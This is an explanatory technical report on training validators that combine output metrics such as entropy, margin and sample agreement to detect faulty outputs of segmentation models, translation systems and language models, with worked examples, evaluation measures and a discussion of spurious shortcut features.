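# Training validators on output metrics to detect faulty AI outputs: feature choice and spurious signals

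## What a learned validator is and how one is trained

A learned validator is a small statistical model that estimates whether another model's output is faulty. It uses a few numbers computed from the output, such as its length or how often the same answer comes back when the question is repeated, rather than comparing the output with the facts. People build validators because the right answer is usually unavailable when the model is used. A hospital that runs a model on a new scan has nothing to compare the result with, and having a person check every output costs too much.

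The base model is the model whose outputs need checking. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) uses the same term. The base model may be a segmentation model that marks which pixels of a scan belong to an organ, a translation system, or a large language model that answers questions. An output is whatever the base model returns for one input. An output metric is a number computed from an output without knowing the right answer. A fault label records whether a past output was faulty or sound. The validator is a trained model that turns output metrics into an estimated probability of a fault. Using a single score means putting a cut-off on one output metric without training anything to combine it with others.

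Researchers use "metric" both for the numbers that go into a validator and for the numbers that grade it. This report calls the first kind output metrics and the second kind evaluation measures. Precision is an evaluation measure because computing it requires fault labels, whereas entropy is an output metric that needs only the base model's probabilities. The validator itself also has several names. Taskazan and colleagues call it a performance predictor or meta-model, and Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) call it a calibrator in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*.

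### Collecting and labelling past outputs

Training a validator starts with a collection of the base model's past outputs. These should come from inputs the base model was not trained on, since a model usually does better on its training data and would look too reliable there. In *MPP*, Ghanta, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) set aside part of their data, ran the trained base model on it, and used the model's errors as labels for a second model.

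A person or an automated check then has to decide which outputs were faulty. For numerical predictions, Ghanta and colleagues used a tolerance band, counting a prediction as sound if it fell within a chosen distance of the true value and as faulty otherwise. Computer programs allow a direct test. In *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) compiled 10,000 short programs written by a small language model, compared what each printed with what it should have printed, and found that 6,182 failed.

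Free-text answers are harder to label, because a right answer can take many forms. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues used ROUGE, a standard score, to measure the word overlap between each answer and a reference answer, and accepted any answer that scored above 0.3. This rule takes little computation, but it would accept "Normandy is in Denmark" when the reference is "Normandy is in France", because the two share three of their four words. Other researchers use a judge model, a second language model that grades the answer. The judge's instructions determine what counts as a fault. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the judge must mark an answer false if it is only partially correct.

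The labelling method can greatly change the measured fault rate. In the mathematics part of their work, Ermilova and colleagues labelled the same 6,845 solutions twice. One judge model, which had reference solutions, labelled 392 as faulty (6%), while another, using a protocol that needs no reference, labelled 3,393 as faulty (50%). Because both the judge model and the protocol differed, the counts alone cannot show which caused the gap. A validator trained on either set of labels would learn to predict which solutions that judge labels faulty.

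Training uses the correct answer only to label examples. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, trains a classifier to predict whether a language model has answered a factual question correctly, and the classifier never receives the correct answer as an input. A validator that needed it would be useless on new questions, where the answer isn't known.

### The families of output metrics

The next job is to compute the same output metrics for every labelled output. Some need only the text or the label that the base model returned; these are black-box metrics. White-box metrics need the base model's probabilities or its internal state. The choice is often out of the developer's hands. As Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note, many commercial interfaces to language models do not return token probabilities. (A token is a word or piece of a word,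 the unit in which such models write.)

Probability is the most direct white-box metric. For a classifier, the metric is the probability it gave the class it chose. A language model gives a probability to each token, so these must be combined to score a whole answer. Multiplying them together penalises long answers, so Bouchard and Chauhan take the geometric mean, (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L) for an answer of L tokens. They also use the minimum, which is the probability of the least likely token. For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the minimum is 0.1. One doubtful word, such as a date in an otherwise routine sentence, lowers the minimum more than the geometric mean.

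Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options, including those the base model did not choose. For one token or one classification, it is H = −Σ p_v log p_v, where p_v is the probability of option v and the sum runs over every option. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. A long answer yields hundreds of entropies, which the developer has to reduce to a fixed set of numbers. Ermilova and colleagues use averages and standard deviations. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) keeps some information about order in time. For each of several uncertainty signals, it records the average early, midway and late in the model's written reasoning, the slope of the signal, and how closely the signal follows a straight line.

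The margin is the probability of the top option minus that of the runner-up. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of models that check biomedical claims, reports it alongside entropy and the top probability. Margin and entropy can disagree about how safe a choice is. Suppose that a base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.5 and a single rival the other 0.5. The margin is 0 and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If the rival's share is instead split evenly among fifty options, each gets 0.01 and the top probability is still 0.5. The margin rises to 0.49, which suggests a safer choice, but the entropy rises to 2.65, which suggests a more doubtful one.

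A developer can measure agreement across repeated samples without using probabilities. The developer puts the same question to the base model m more times, with some randomness switched on, and counts how many of the new answers match the original. The simplest measure, which Bouchard and Chauhan call the exact match rate, is the number of matches divided by m. It suits short answers with a fixed form but fails when the wording varies. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead group the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to one group if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if ten answers all share one meaning and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

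Pedapati and colleagues also vary the prompt. They translate it into French and back, shuffle some of its sentences or remove common words, and then count the distinct meanings among the answers. All these methods require extra runs of the base model. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question, and Bouchard and Chauhan used fifteen.

Self-rated confidence comes from asking the base model to rate its own answer. *LLM Microscope* asks for a number from 0 to 100. Bouchard and Chauhan ask for "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", and score the reply as 1, 0 or 0.5. A white-box variant called P(True) can be used where token probabilities are available. It is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is right. *LLM Microscope* also asks for a rating before the model has written an answer. With no answer to rate, that number can reflect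 only the model's estimate of how hard the question is.

Size and length are the easiest metrics to compute, such as the number of tokens in an answer or the number of pixels in the region a segmentation model has marked. Kamath and colleagues gave their validator seven numbers: the five highest probabilities, the length of the predicted answer and the length of the passage that the question was about. Passage length is, strictly speaking, question-side information rather than an output metric, because it depends only on the input.

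### Splitting the data and fitting the model

Each past output is a row of numbers with a fault label at the end. Before fitting a model, the developer splits the rows into one set for training, one for tuning choices such as model complexity, and one for the final test. Kamath and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples, tuned on 800 and tested on 8,000 others. When labelled outputs are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. Grünefeld and colleagues split their data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

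The usual first choice of validator is logistic regression:

p = σ(b + w·m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here m is the list of output metrics, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and w·m is the sum of the metrics, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability of a fault. Many researchers predict correctness instead, which only reverses the signs of w and b. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does this with the same formula and uses one minus the result as the uncertainty.

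Suppose a validator uses two metrics, entropy and agreement. The developer standardises each one by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Training produces b = −2.0, a weight of 0.9 for entropy and a weight of −1.1 for agreement. As one would expect, high entropy raises the predicted probability of a fault and high agreement lowers it. An output that is average on both metrics gets a probability of σ(−2.0), or about 0.12.

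Suppose an output has standardised entropy 1.2 and standardised agreement −0.8. The sum is −2.0 + (0.9 × 1.2) + (−1.1 × −0.8) = −2.0 + 1.08 + 0.88 = −0.04, and p = σ(−0.04), about 0.49. The system flags this output if the threshold is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6. Neither metric alone would have raised p above 0.3, since p would be 0.28 with the same entropy and average agreement, and 0.25 with the same agreement and average entropy.

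Fitting means finding the b and w that make the predicted probabilities best match the fault labels. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which adds −log p for each faulty output and −log(1 − p) for each sound one. A faulty output given a probability of 0.49 adds 0.71, and one given 0.12 adds 2.1, so confident mistakes count most. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, fit their logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to push the weights of unhelpful metrics to exactly zero. They also train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A forest can learn that high entropy suggests a fault only when agreement is low, which the formula above cannot express. They keep whichever of the two models does better.

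### Choosing a threshold and acting on it

The developer picks a probability threshold, and the system treats every output above it as suspect. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that the right threshold depends on how harmful missed faults are relative to false alarms. Suppose a review costs 2 euros, always catches the fault, and saves 20 euros when it does. If p is the probability that an output is faulty, reviewing it is worthwhile when 20p is more than 2, so the threshold should be 0.1. This calculation works only if p is a trustworthy probability. It can't be done with a metric that merely tends to be higher for faulty outputs, which is Mbacke and colleagues' main reason for preferring probabilities to raw scores.

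Depending on the setting, the system can respond to a flag by showing a warning, withholding the output, looking for better evidence, or passing the case to a human reviewer, who then spends time on likely faults rather than a random sample. Withholding flagged outputs can considerably improve the quality of the rest, even with a single score. Bouchard and Chauhan found that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered 28% of a set of real search-engine questions. Among answers with a confidence score above 0.6, computed from repeated samples, 63% were correct. However, withholding the other answers also keeps some correct ones from users.

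### Evaluation measures

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty outputs that the validator flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a validator flags 150, of which 60 are faulty. Its precision is 60/150, or 0.40, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Precision also falls when faults become rarer.

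AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a higher fault probability than a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two faulty outputs have fault probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and two sound ones have 0.5 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one faulty and one sound output. Three are in the right order and one (0.4 against 0.5) is not, so the AUROC is 0.75.

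Because AUROC looks only at the order, it is blind to whether the probabilities are true to life. That property is calibration: among outputs to which the validator gives 0.2, about 20% should turn out faulty. Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the departures from it. The evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed share of faults, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

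ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |observed fault rate in bin k − average p in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of outputs in bin k and n the total.

A validator can be well calibrated but bad at ranking outputs, or the reverse. Mbacke and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns the average rate to every output, which is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything. They found the reverse when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate its answers to a set of search questions. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.715 but were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.322. Temperature scaling, which rescales the ratings with a single fitted number and keeps their order, reduced the ECE to 0.016.

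### Judging a whole batch

A validator can also estimate how many outputs in a batch are faulty, which is useful when an operations team suspects that a deployed model is getting worse. The simplest way is to average the fault probabilities. Three outputs with fault probabilities of 0.49, 0.28 and 0.12 give an expected fault rate of about 30%, while counting those above a threshold of 0.5 gives zero. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2020) found that averaging estimated a base model's accuracy better than counting yes-or-no verdicts.

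Calibration errors directly bias such an estimate, even if the validator ranks outputs well. Ghanta and colleagues' early results were mixed. Their second model correctly estimated the base model's accuracy as 0.92 on one set of sensor data, but on a set of turbine data it estimated 0.85 when the true accuracy was 0.51. The second model received the same inputs as the base model and no output metrics, so it used only question-side information.

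### Shortcuts

The fitting procedure does not test why a metric correlates with faults. It can therefore learn a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with faults in the labelled history but not because of the fault, so the correlation can fail in use. In an example from medical imaging, researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American health system, trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. A knee contains no information about either habit, yet the networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to the figures that Medical Independent (2025), an Irish medical newspaper, quotes from the study. Such networks can pick up incidental differences between images, for example in the X-ray equipment, that correlate with the patients' habits.

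A validator can go wrong in the same way. For example, most of the labelled faults might date from a month when an older version of the base model ended every answer with a stock disclaimer. The disclaimer's tokens have very high probability, so they lower the average entropy, and the validator learns to treat low entropy as a sign of a fault. Once the disclaimer is gone, that rule is useless or harmful. Testing on a random tenth of the same history would not reveal the problem, because a random split leaves the same biases in the training and test data (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

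## Three views on whether to train a validator

Researchers disagree about whether to train a validator, partly because it may learn shortcuts. Some would train one on every output metric they can compute. Others prefer a single score or handwritten rules. A third group thinks shortcuts in the test data have inflated the published results of all these methods, and wants the shortcuts measured before trusting any of the detectors.

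### The case for training on many metrics

A single score seems to have the advantage of needing no labelled data. Mbacke and colleagues answer that in practice it does need some, because nobody should deploy a score without checking on labelled examples that it picks out the faulty answers in the task at hand. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, add that the labels a developer needs to find the best single score are already enough to train a combination. (UQ is uncertainty quantification, and a hallucination is a fluent but false answer.)

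Suppose a developer has 300 labelled answers and ten candidate scores. To compare the scores, the developer must compute all ten for every answer, which produces the same table that logistic regression takes as input. Training a validator requires holding back some of the 300 answers for the final test, but so does picking the best of the ten scores, since the top score may have done best by chance.

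Different metrics also respond to different problems. The entropy of an answer's tokens rises when a language model splits its probability between two facts or between two phrasings of the same fact. Agreement in meaning across repeated samples helps distinguish these cases, so the two metrics together are more informative than entropy alone. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), which deals with language models that grade students' work, similarly treats the model's confidence as a sign of what the model lacks and variation in meaning as a sign that the response is ambiguous. Because these signals are on different scales and may interact, the paper combines them with a trained classifier.

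The last argument is that training produces probabilities. It follows from the cross-entropy that the fitting procedure minimises. Take all the outputs that share the same metric values, and let q be the share of them that are faulty. If the validator gives each of them the probability p, the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.2, a p of 0.2 costs 0.50, while 0.05 costs 0.64 and 0.5 costs 0.69. The true fault rate is the cheapest answer, so fitting pushes the validator towards it. Nothing pushes a raw score such as entropy to match fault rates.

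Mbacke and colleagues go further and argue that, under mild conditions, adding an informative metric cannot make the ideal validator's probabilities worse. That is true of an ideal validator, but one fitted to 200 outputs can easily get worse as the developer adds metrics. They acknowledge that their method needs a fairly large labelled dataset and a separate classifier for each dataset. The method does use the labelled data in a way that ordinary scores do not, by finding the 20 past questions most similar to each new one and giving the validator the base model's accuracy on them.

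### The case for a single score or explicit rules

A logistic regression on twenty metrics has 21 parameters to fit, including the constant. If a developer has 200 labelled outputs and a tenth of them are faulty, the data contain only 20 faults, so some of the weights will reflect chance features of those 20 outputs. A validator that uses a single score has only a threshold to set. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) raises two objections to trained hallucination detectors: they depend on costly human labels, and they often fail to carry over to new subjects.

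A single score is also easier to inspect. If the system flags an answer because ten samples gave six different dates, a reviewer can check that reason. A flag from a random forest of 500 trees, the kind of validator that the paper on grading uses, is harder to explain.

Explicit rules can work without fault labels. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) adapt the assertions that programmers write into code to check conditions that should always hold, such as that a list is not empty. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. The score need not be a probability; zero means the rule detected no problem, and higher numbers mean more serious problems.

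Their main example is a self-driving car with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each sensor has its own model, which draws a box around every vehicle it finds in the data. The rule counts the lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps. If the lidar model reports three vehicles and the camera model has boxes for only two of them, the rule returns 1. At least one of the models must be wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. As written, the rule doesn't count vehicles that only the camera model finds, so a careful developer would run the check both ways.

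Other rules compare a model's outputs with one another. If a video model detects a car in one frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the third, the car was probably there throughout. European guidelines ask for at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, so a heart-trace classifier breaks a rule if it switches to another diagnosis and back within 30 seconds. For text, a developer might require that a sentiment classifier's verdict stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* suggests that the system can return control to a human operator when an output breaks a rule.

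The best argument for such rules is that they can catch faults the base model makes with high confidence. Entropy and top probability do not reveal these faults, so a validator trained only on such metrics has little information for detecting them. A rule can draw on other sources, such as a second sensor or the fact that cars do not vanish for a thirtieth of a second.

However, someone has to think of the rule first. A rule for vehicles that overlap impossibly is easy to write, but one for a wrong date in a biography is much harder. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues later reduced the need for hand-written specifications with Fixy, a system that learns from data which values are ordinary, so that it rates a vehicle speed of 30 miles per hour as likely and 300 as unlikely. Developers can also combine rules with validators by giving a validator a rule's severity score as an output metric.

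### The case for measuring shortcuts first

Researchers usually judge detectors on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with labelled answers. A high score shows that something in the data correlates with the fault labels, but it doesn't show what. According to this view, the correlation is often a by-product of how people built the benchmark, and no one should trust a validator until its developers have ruled this out.

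Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, object to benchmarks that put a correct answer and a false one into the same prompt. If the false answers are worded differently from the correct ones, a detector can tell them apart by wording alone, without measuring the base model's uncertainty. They propose a control that compares only the texts of the answers and has no access to the base model, and they flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. A flag means that the benchmark offers no good evidence that the detector uses anything beyond wording, but it does not prove that the detector relies on wording, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

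The labels can also create a shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* points out that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE are sensitive to length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the base model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, is 0.29. With the common cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled faulty, whereas "Paris" alone scores 1. The labels then partly reflect length, so any metric that rises with length will look like a good detector.

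Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a detector can also use the question as a shortcut, scoring well by recognising subjects in which the base model is weak.

These criticisms apply to single scores as well as to trained validators, but training raises the risk because the fitting procedure will use anything that correlates with the labels. Not all the critics reject training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include their own trained detector in their comparison, and they ask for a control alongside every detector.

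### Why not improve the base model instead?

One objection to training a validator is that if it can predict the base model's errors, the developer could presumably use the same information to correct them. *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a post by the monitoring-tool company Evidently AI, presents this as a dilemma. A lender might have a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and train a second "watchdog" model on the same customer data to learn from the first one's mistakes. Either the data contain no further signal, so the mistakes have no pattern and the watchdog learns nothing, or there is a pattern and a better lending model could learn it. The company advises retraining the model and adding rules and checks for unusual inputs.

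The dilemma leaves out a common case. Suppose 5% of one group of borrowers default and 45% of another, and nothing in the data divides the groups further. "Will repay" is the best yes-or-no prediction for both groups, so retraining can't improve it, yet it is wrong nine times as often in the second group. A well-calibrated lending model would output this risk itself, and a single score would be enough. But many models are badly calibrated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) note in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* that most training procedures optimize for the right label and do not explicitly make confidence match the chance of failure.

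They also reply that knowing an output is wrong often helps little in finding the right one. A developer can reverse a yes-or-no answer that is probably wrong. But a segmentation model that sorts the pixels of a 100-by-100 image into organ and background has 2^10,000 possible outputs, and learning that one is wrong rules out only that one. Also, some vision systems follow fixed geometrical procedures and were never trained, so they cannot be retrained.

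Evidently AI concedes one exception, for base models that someone else owns or that regulations have frozen. It calls this an artificial limitation, but it is the normal situation for companies that rent a language model through a commercial interface, which have at best limited means of retraining it. A separate validator suits them because they can add it to a finished system. The drawback, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), is that the base model's training cannot take into account which cases the system will withhold. Training both models together would let the base model ignore those cases and concentrate on the rest, but that requires an algorithm designed for that pair of models and usually more computation.

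The objection also depends on both models having the same inputs. Many output metrics, such as the agreement among ten samples, exist only after the base model has answered. A developer could build that agreement into the system, for example by returning the most common answer, and sometimes should. The new system would still make mistakes, so its outputs would also need checking.

If a developer owns the base model and its faults cluster on recognisable inputs, the objection is right and retraining should come first. The same flagged cases can be used for both validation and retraining. Stanford DAWN recommends having people relabel the video frames that trigger an assertion, then retraining the base model on them.

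### Where the views part

Whether combining metrics helps depends partly on how much labelled data there is, and a developer can check it directly. The method in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* fits a combination, compares it with every single score on validation data, and discards the combination if any single score does strictly better.

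The dispute over length and question-side information is harder to settle because the answer depends on what the validator is for. Zhang and colleagues deliberately use only the input. If a robot's camera frame is badly overexposed, the robot can skip it without running the segmentation model, and it doesn't matter that any other model would have struggled with it too. The classifier in the grading paper uses the length of the student's answer, which is also question-side information because that answer is the grading model's input. Seo and colleagues want to know whether a model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge, and such clues contaminate that test. Relying on these clues is also risky in practice if the mix of subjects or the usual length of answers is likely to change.

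All of this assumes that the metrics differ at least slightly between faulty and correct outputs. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that they may not when a language model has learned a false association from its training data, because the model then makes the error confidently. No single score or weighting of confidence metrics would expose such a fault. Detecting it would require outside information, such as a rule or a reference source.

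A developer could test most of these claims by comparing a trained validator with the best single score and with a control model that receives only answer length and question-side information. People would label the test outputs, which should come from a period or subject not used in fitting. The validator's lead over the single score would measure the value of combining metrics, and its lead over the control would measure what the other metrics add. The developer could then repeat the test on only the outputs that the base model gave with high confidence. An AUROC near 0.5 there would mean that the chosen metrics cannot separate confident faults from confident correct answers.

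## Whether several metrics detect faults better than one

If training on many metrics helps, a validator should detect faults better than the best single metric on outputs not used in fitting. Researchers have compared the two on translated words, image segments, computer programs and language-model answers. The validator usually does better, but how much better depends heavily on which single metric it is compared with.

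### Early results in machine translation

Raybaud, Lavecchia and colleagues (2009), in *New Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, scored each word of French translations that a statistical system had produced from English. One score reflected how often the word occurs in the same sentences as the other words of the translation. Another reflected how often it occurs in translations of the English words in the original. Both used mutual information:

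MI(x, y) = p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))],

where p(x) is the share of sentences that contain x and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The value is high for "ask" and "question" and very low for "poetry" and "economic". Two more scores came from models of French word order and grammar.

They labelled the words of 819 translated sentences by hand, fitted a weighted sum of the scores on 600 sentences and tested it on the other 219. Combining the two mutual-information scores reduced the error rate, the share of words misjudged, to 0.251, from 0.368 for the better score alone. Most of that gain came from accepting more words. The combination accepted 76% of the correct words, up from 62% for the better score, but caught only 66% of the wrong ones, down from 72%. The published rates imply that about nine words in ten were correct, so accepting every word would have given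 an error rate of about 0.10.

The harmonic mean of those two rates is a fairer measure, because it does not depend on how rare faults are. The combination reached 0.708. Raybaud and colleagues report 0.700 for the best single score, but that score's two rates give a harmonic mean of 0.67. The gain is small either way, and adding the word-order and grammar scores did not improve the result further.

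Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether a translation system's own probabilities could replace training on labels. Professional translators rated translations in six language pairs from 0 to 100. Two neural networks learned to predict the ratings from 7,000 rated sentences per pair. The single scores, computed from the translation system itself, needed no ratings. The best of them used dropout, which here meant running the system 30 times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. One averaged the log-probability of the translation over the runs, and another measured how similar the resulting translations were to each other.

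These dropout scores were competitive with the stronger trained network in four of the six language pairs. For Nepali to English, the similarity score had a correlation of 0.600 with the human ratings, compared with 0.546 for the network. For Romanian to English, the network had the higher correlation, 0.763 compared with 0.693.

The trained networks read the sentences themselves and received none of the translation system's probabilities, so that result does not count against combining metrics. One example from the same work is a good argument for combining them. Two translations from Estonian had almost the same average log-probability, −0.50 and −0.48, but the translators rated one 62 and the other 1. In the bad translation, the probabilities swung between very high for common function words and low for the words that carried the meaning. A standard deviation captures those swings, which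 are lost in an average.

### Finding phantom objects in images

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, built a validator for segmentation networks, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. For each pixel, the network gives a probability to each of q classes. They computed two metrics from these probabilities:

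E = −(1 / log q) · Σ p_v log p_v and D = 1 − (p₁ − p₂).

E is entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. D is one minus the margin between the two most likely classes, so it also increases with uncertainty.

The outputs judged were segments, which are connected patches of pixels with the same predicted class. Rottmann and colleagues averaged E and D separately over each whole segment, its interior and its boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the segment. The separate averages matter because a network's predictions are usually uncertain at the edges of an object, even when it has outlined the object well.

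For example, if interior pixels have an entropy of 0.1 and boundary pixels 0.6, a 10-by-10-pixel square, with 64 interior and 36 boundary pixels, has an average entropy of 0.28. A 3-by-3 square, with one interior and eight boundary pixels, has an average of 0.54. Interior entropy is the same in both segments, but the overall average makes the prediction for the small one look almost twice as uncertain.

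The two pixel metrics, each averaged in three ways, give six metrics per segment. Three more are the pixel counts of the whole segment, its interior and its boundary. Another two are the ratios of the whole and interior counts to the boundary count, which are higher for compact shapes than for thin ones. The ratio of whole to boundary is 2.8 for the 10-by-10 square but 1.5 for a strip of 3 by 33 pixels. The last four multiply these ratios by the matching averages of E and D, for a total of fifteen metrics. The validator also received the segment's average probability for each class, which indicates what kind of object the network predicted.

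The fault label came from intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the segment shares with real objects of the same class, divided by the number that either covers. A segment was labeled faulty if its IoU was exactly 0, as when the network marks a pedestrian where there is none. A car segment that covers only the corner of a real car counts as sound, so the label does not capture inaccurate outlines. This validator also cannot flag objects that the network misses entirely, because they produce no segment.

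Rottmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, minimising the cross-entropy plus λ Σ |w_j|, where w_j is the weight of metric j. When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, the metrics enter the model one after another, which roughly shows what each adds. The interior average of D entered first. The boundary average of D and the predicted class brought the next clear gain. A subset of the metrics did almost as well as the full set.

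They tested the method with a strong network (Xception65) and a lighter one (MobilenetV2) on 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a public collection of images from German towns. They also tested it on brain scans, where the segments were parts of tumours.

| Base model | Segments | Share faulty | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65, street scenes | 45,194 | 25% | 0.779 | 0.877 |
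| MobilenetV2, street scenes | 42,261 | 42% | 0.767 | 0.868 |
| 2D network, brain scans | 22,242 | 12% | 0.867 | 0.919 |
| 3D network, brain scans | 24,397 | 14% | 0.867 | 0.916 |

For Xception65, the validator caught 6,851 of the 11,331 false segments, or 60%. Its accuracy of 81.9% implies about 3,700 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the segments it flagged were false. For MobilenetV2, it caught 85% of the false segments, even though its AUROC was slightly lower. This is probably because false segments were more common there, which raises the estimated probabilities and pushes more segments over the threshold. Recall at a fixed threshold is therefore a poor way to compare validators for different base models.

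Accuracy is also misleading when faults are rare. On the brain scans with the 2D network, a system that never flagged anything would have been right 88.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the validator and 88.0% for entropy alone.

The ten-point lead in street scenes overstates the benefit of combining metrics, because entropy was not the best single metric. A second experiment by Rottmann and colleagues shows this most clearly. They used linear regression to predict the IoU itself, adjusted so that it did not penalise an object split into several well-placed segments. For Xception65, the full set of metrics explained 75% of the variance in IoU, compared with 49% for entropy.

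A linear regression on one metric explains a share of the variance equal to the square of that metric's correlation with the target. Entropy had a correlation of −0.70, which gives the reported 49%. The interior average of D had a correlation of −0.855, so it would explain 73% by itself. About 24 of the 26 points gained over entropy therefore came from using a better single metric, and only 2 came from adding the others. The apparent benefit of combining metrics can depend heavily on the chosen baseline. For MobilenetV2, the best single metric would explain 72% and the full set explained 81%, so combining metrics added about 9 points. These figures are for IoU, and the split may differ for detecting phantom objects.

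### Later validators for segments and classifiers

In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, a review of their follow-up work, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to give the validator more information. The first runs the segmentation network on several nested crops of the same image, resized to a common size, and measures how the predictions vary. This is similar to asking a language model the same question several times. Adding these metrics and replacing the linear validator with a small neural network produced a gain of about three percentage points, about half from the new metrics and half from the new validator.

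The second uses video. An algorithm follows each segment from frame to frame, and the validator receives the segment's metrics from up to ten earlier frames. The best validator used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. In tests on 29 street sequences, it reached an AUROC of 88.7%, five points above a linear validator that used single frames. Gradient boosting benefited less from the earlier frames than a neural network did, so much of the gain may have come from changing the type of validator.

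The video work also shows a way to use fewer human labels. People had labelled only 142 images, so the researchers used the stronger Xception65 network to label others and trained a validator for MobilenetV2 on them. Trained on these machine-made labels alone, the validator reached an AUROC of 86.4%, about two points below the result with human labels. A developer with a slow but accurate model could use it to label training data for a fast model's validator.

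These tests provide less evidence about performance in new places. In the single-frame work, Rottmann and colleagues split the segments at random, so segments from the same image could end up on both sides of the split. Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, came closer to real use. They added a second network that uses estimated distances to find road users the first network missed. The second network also produces extra false segments, which a gradient-boosting validator then removes.

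The validator was trained on Cityscapes and applied to other datasets, including images of Indian roads with animals and auto rickshaws. The area under the precision-recall curve was 97.1% on Cityscapes and up to 93.8% on the other datasets. But these figures describe the whole system, so they do not show how well the validator itself performed on the new datasets.

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, which applies the same idea to classifiers that assign one class to a whole image or to a row of a table. SPROUT is designed for systems in which a wrong classification could cause a critical failure. It computes several uncertainty measures and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to trust the classifier. If the answer is no, it blocks the output before the rest of the system can act on it.

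Some of SPROUT's measures are ordinary output metrics, such as the entropy of the class probabilities or whether a second classifier agrees with the first. Others need only the input. One counts how many of the input's values fall outside their usual range, and another measures how badly a network trained to reproduce normal inputs reproduces this one. SPROUT's designers call the classifier a black box because they do not look inside it, but several measures need its class probabilities, which makes them white-box metrics in the sense used for language models.

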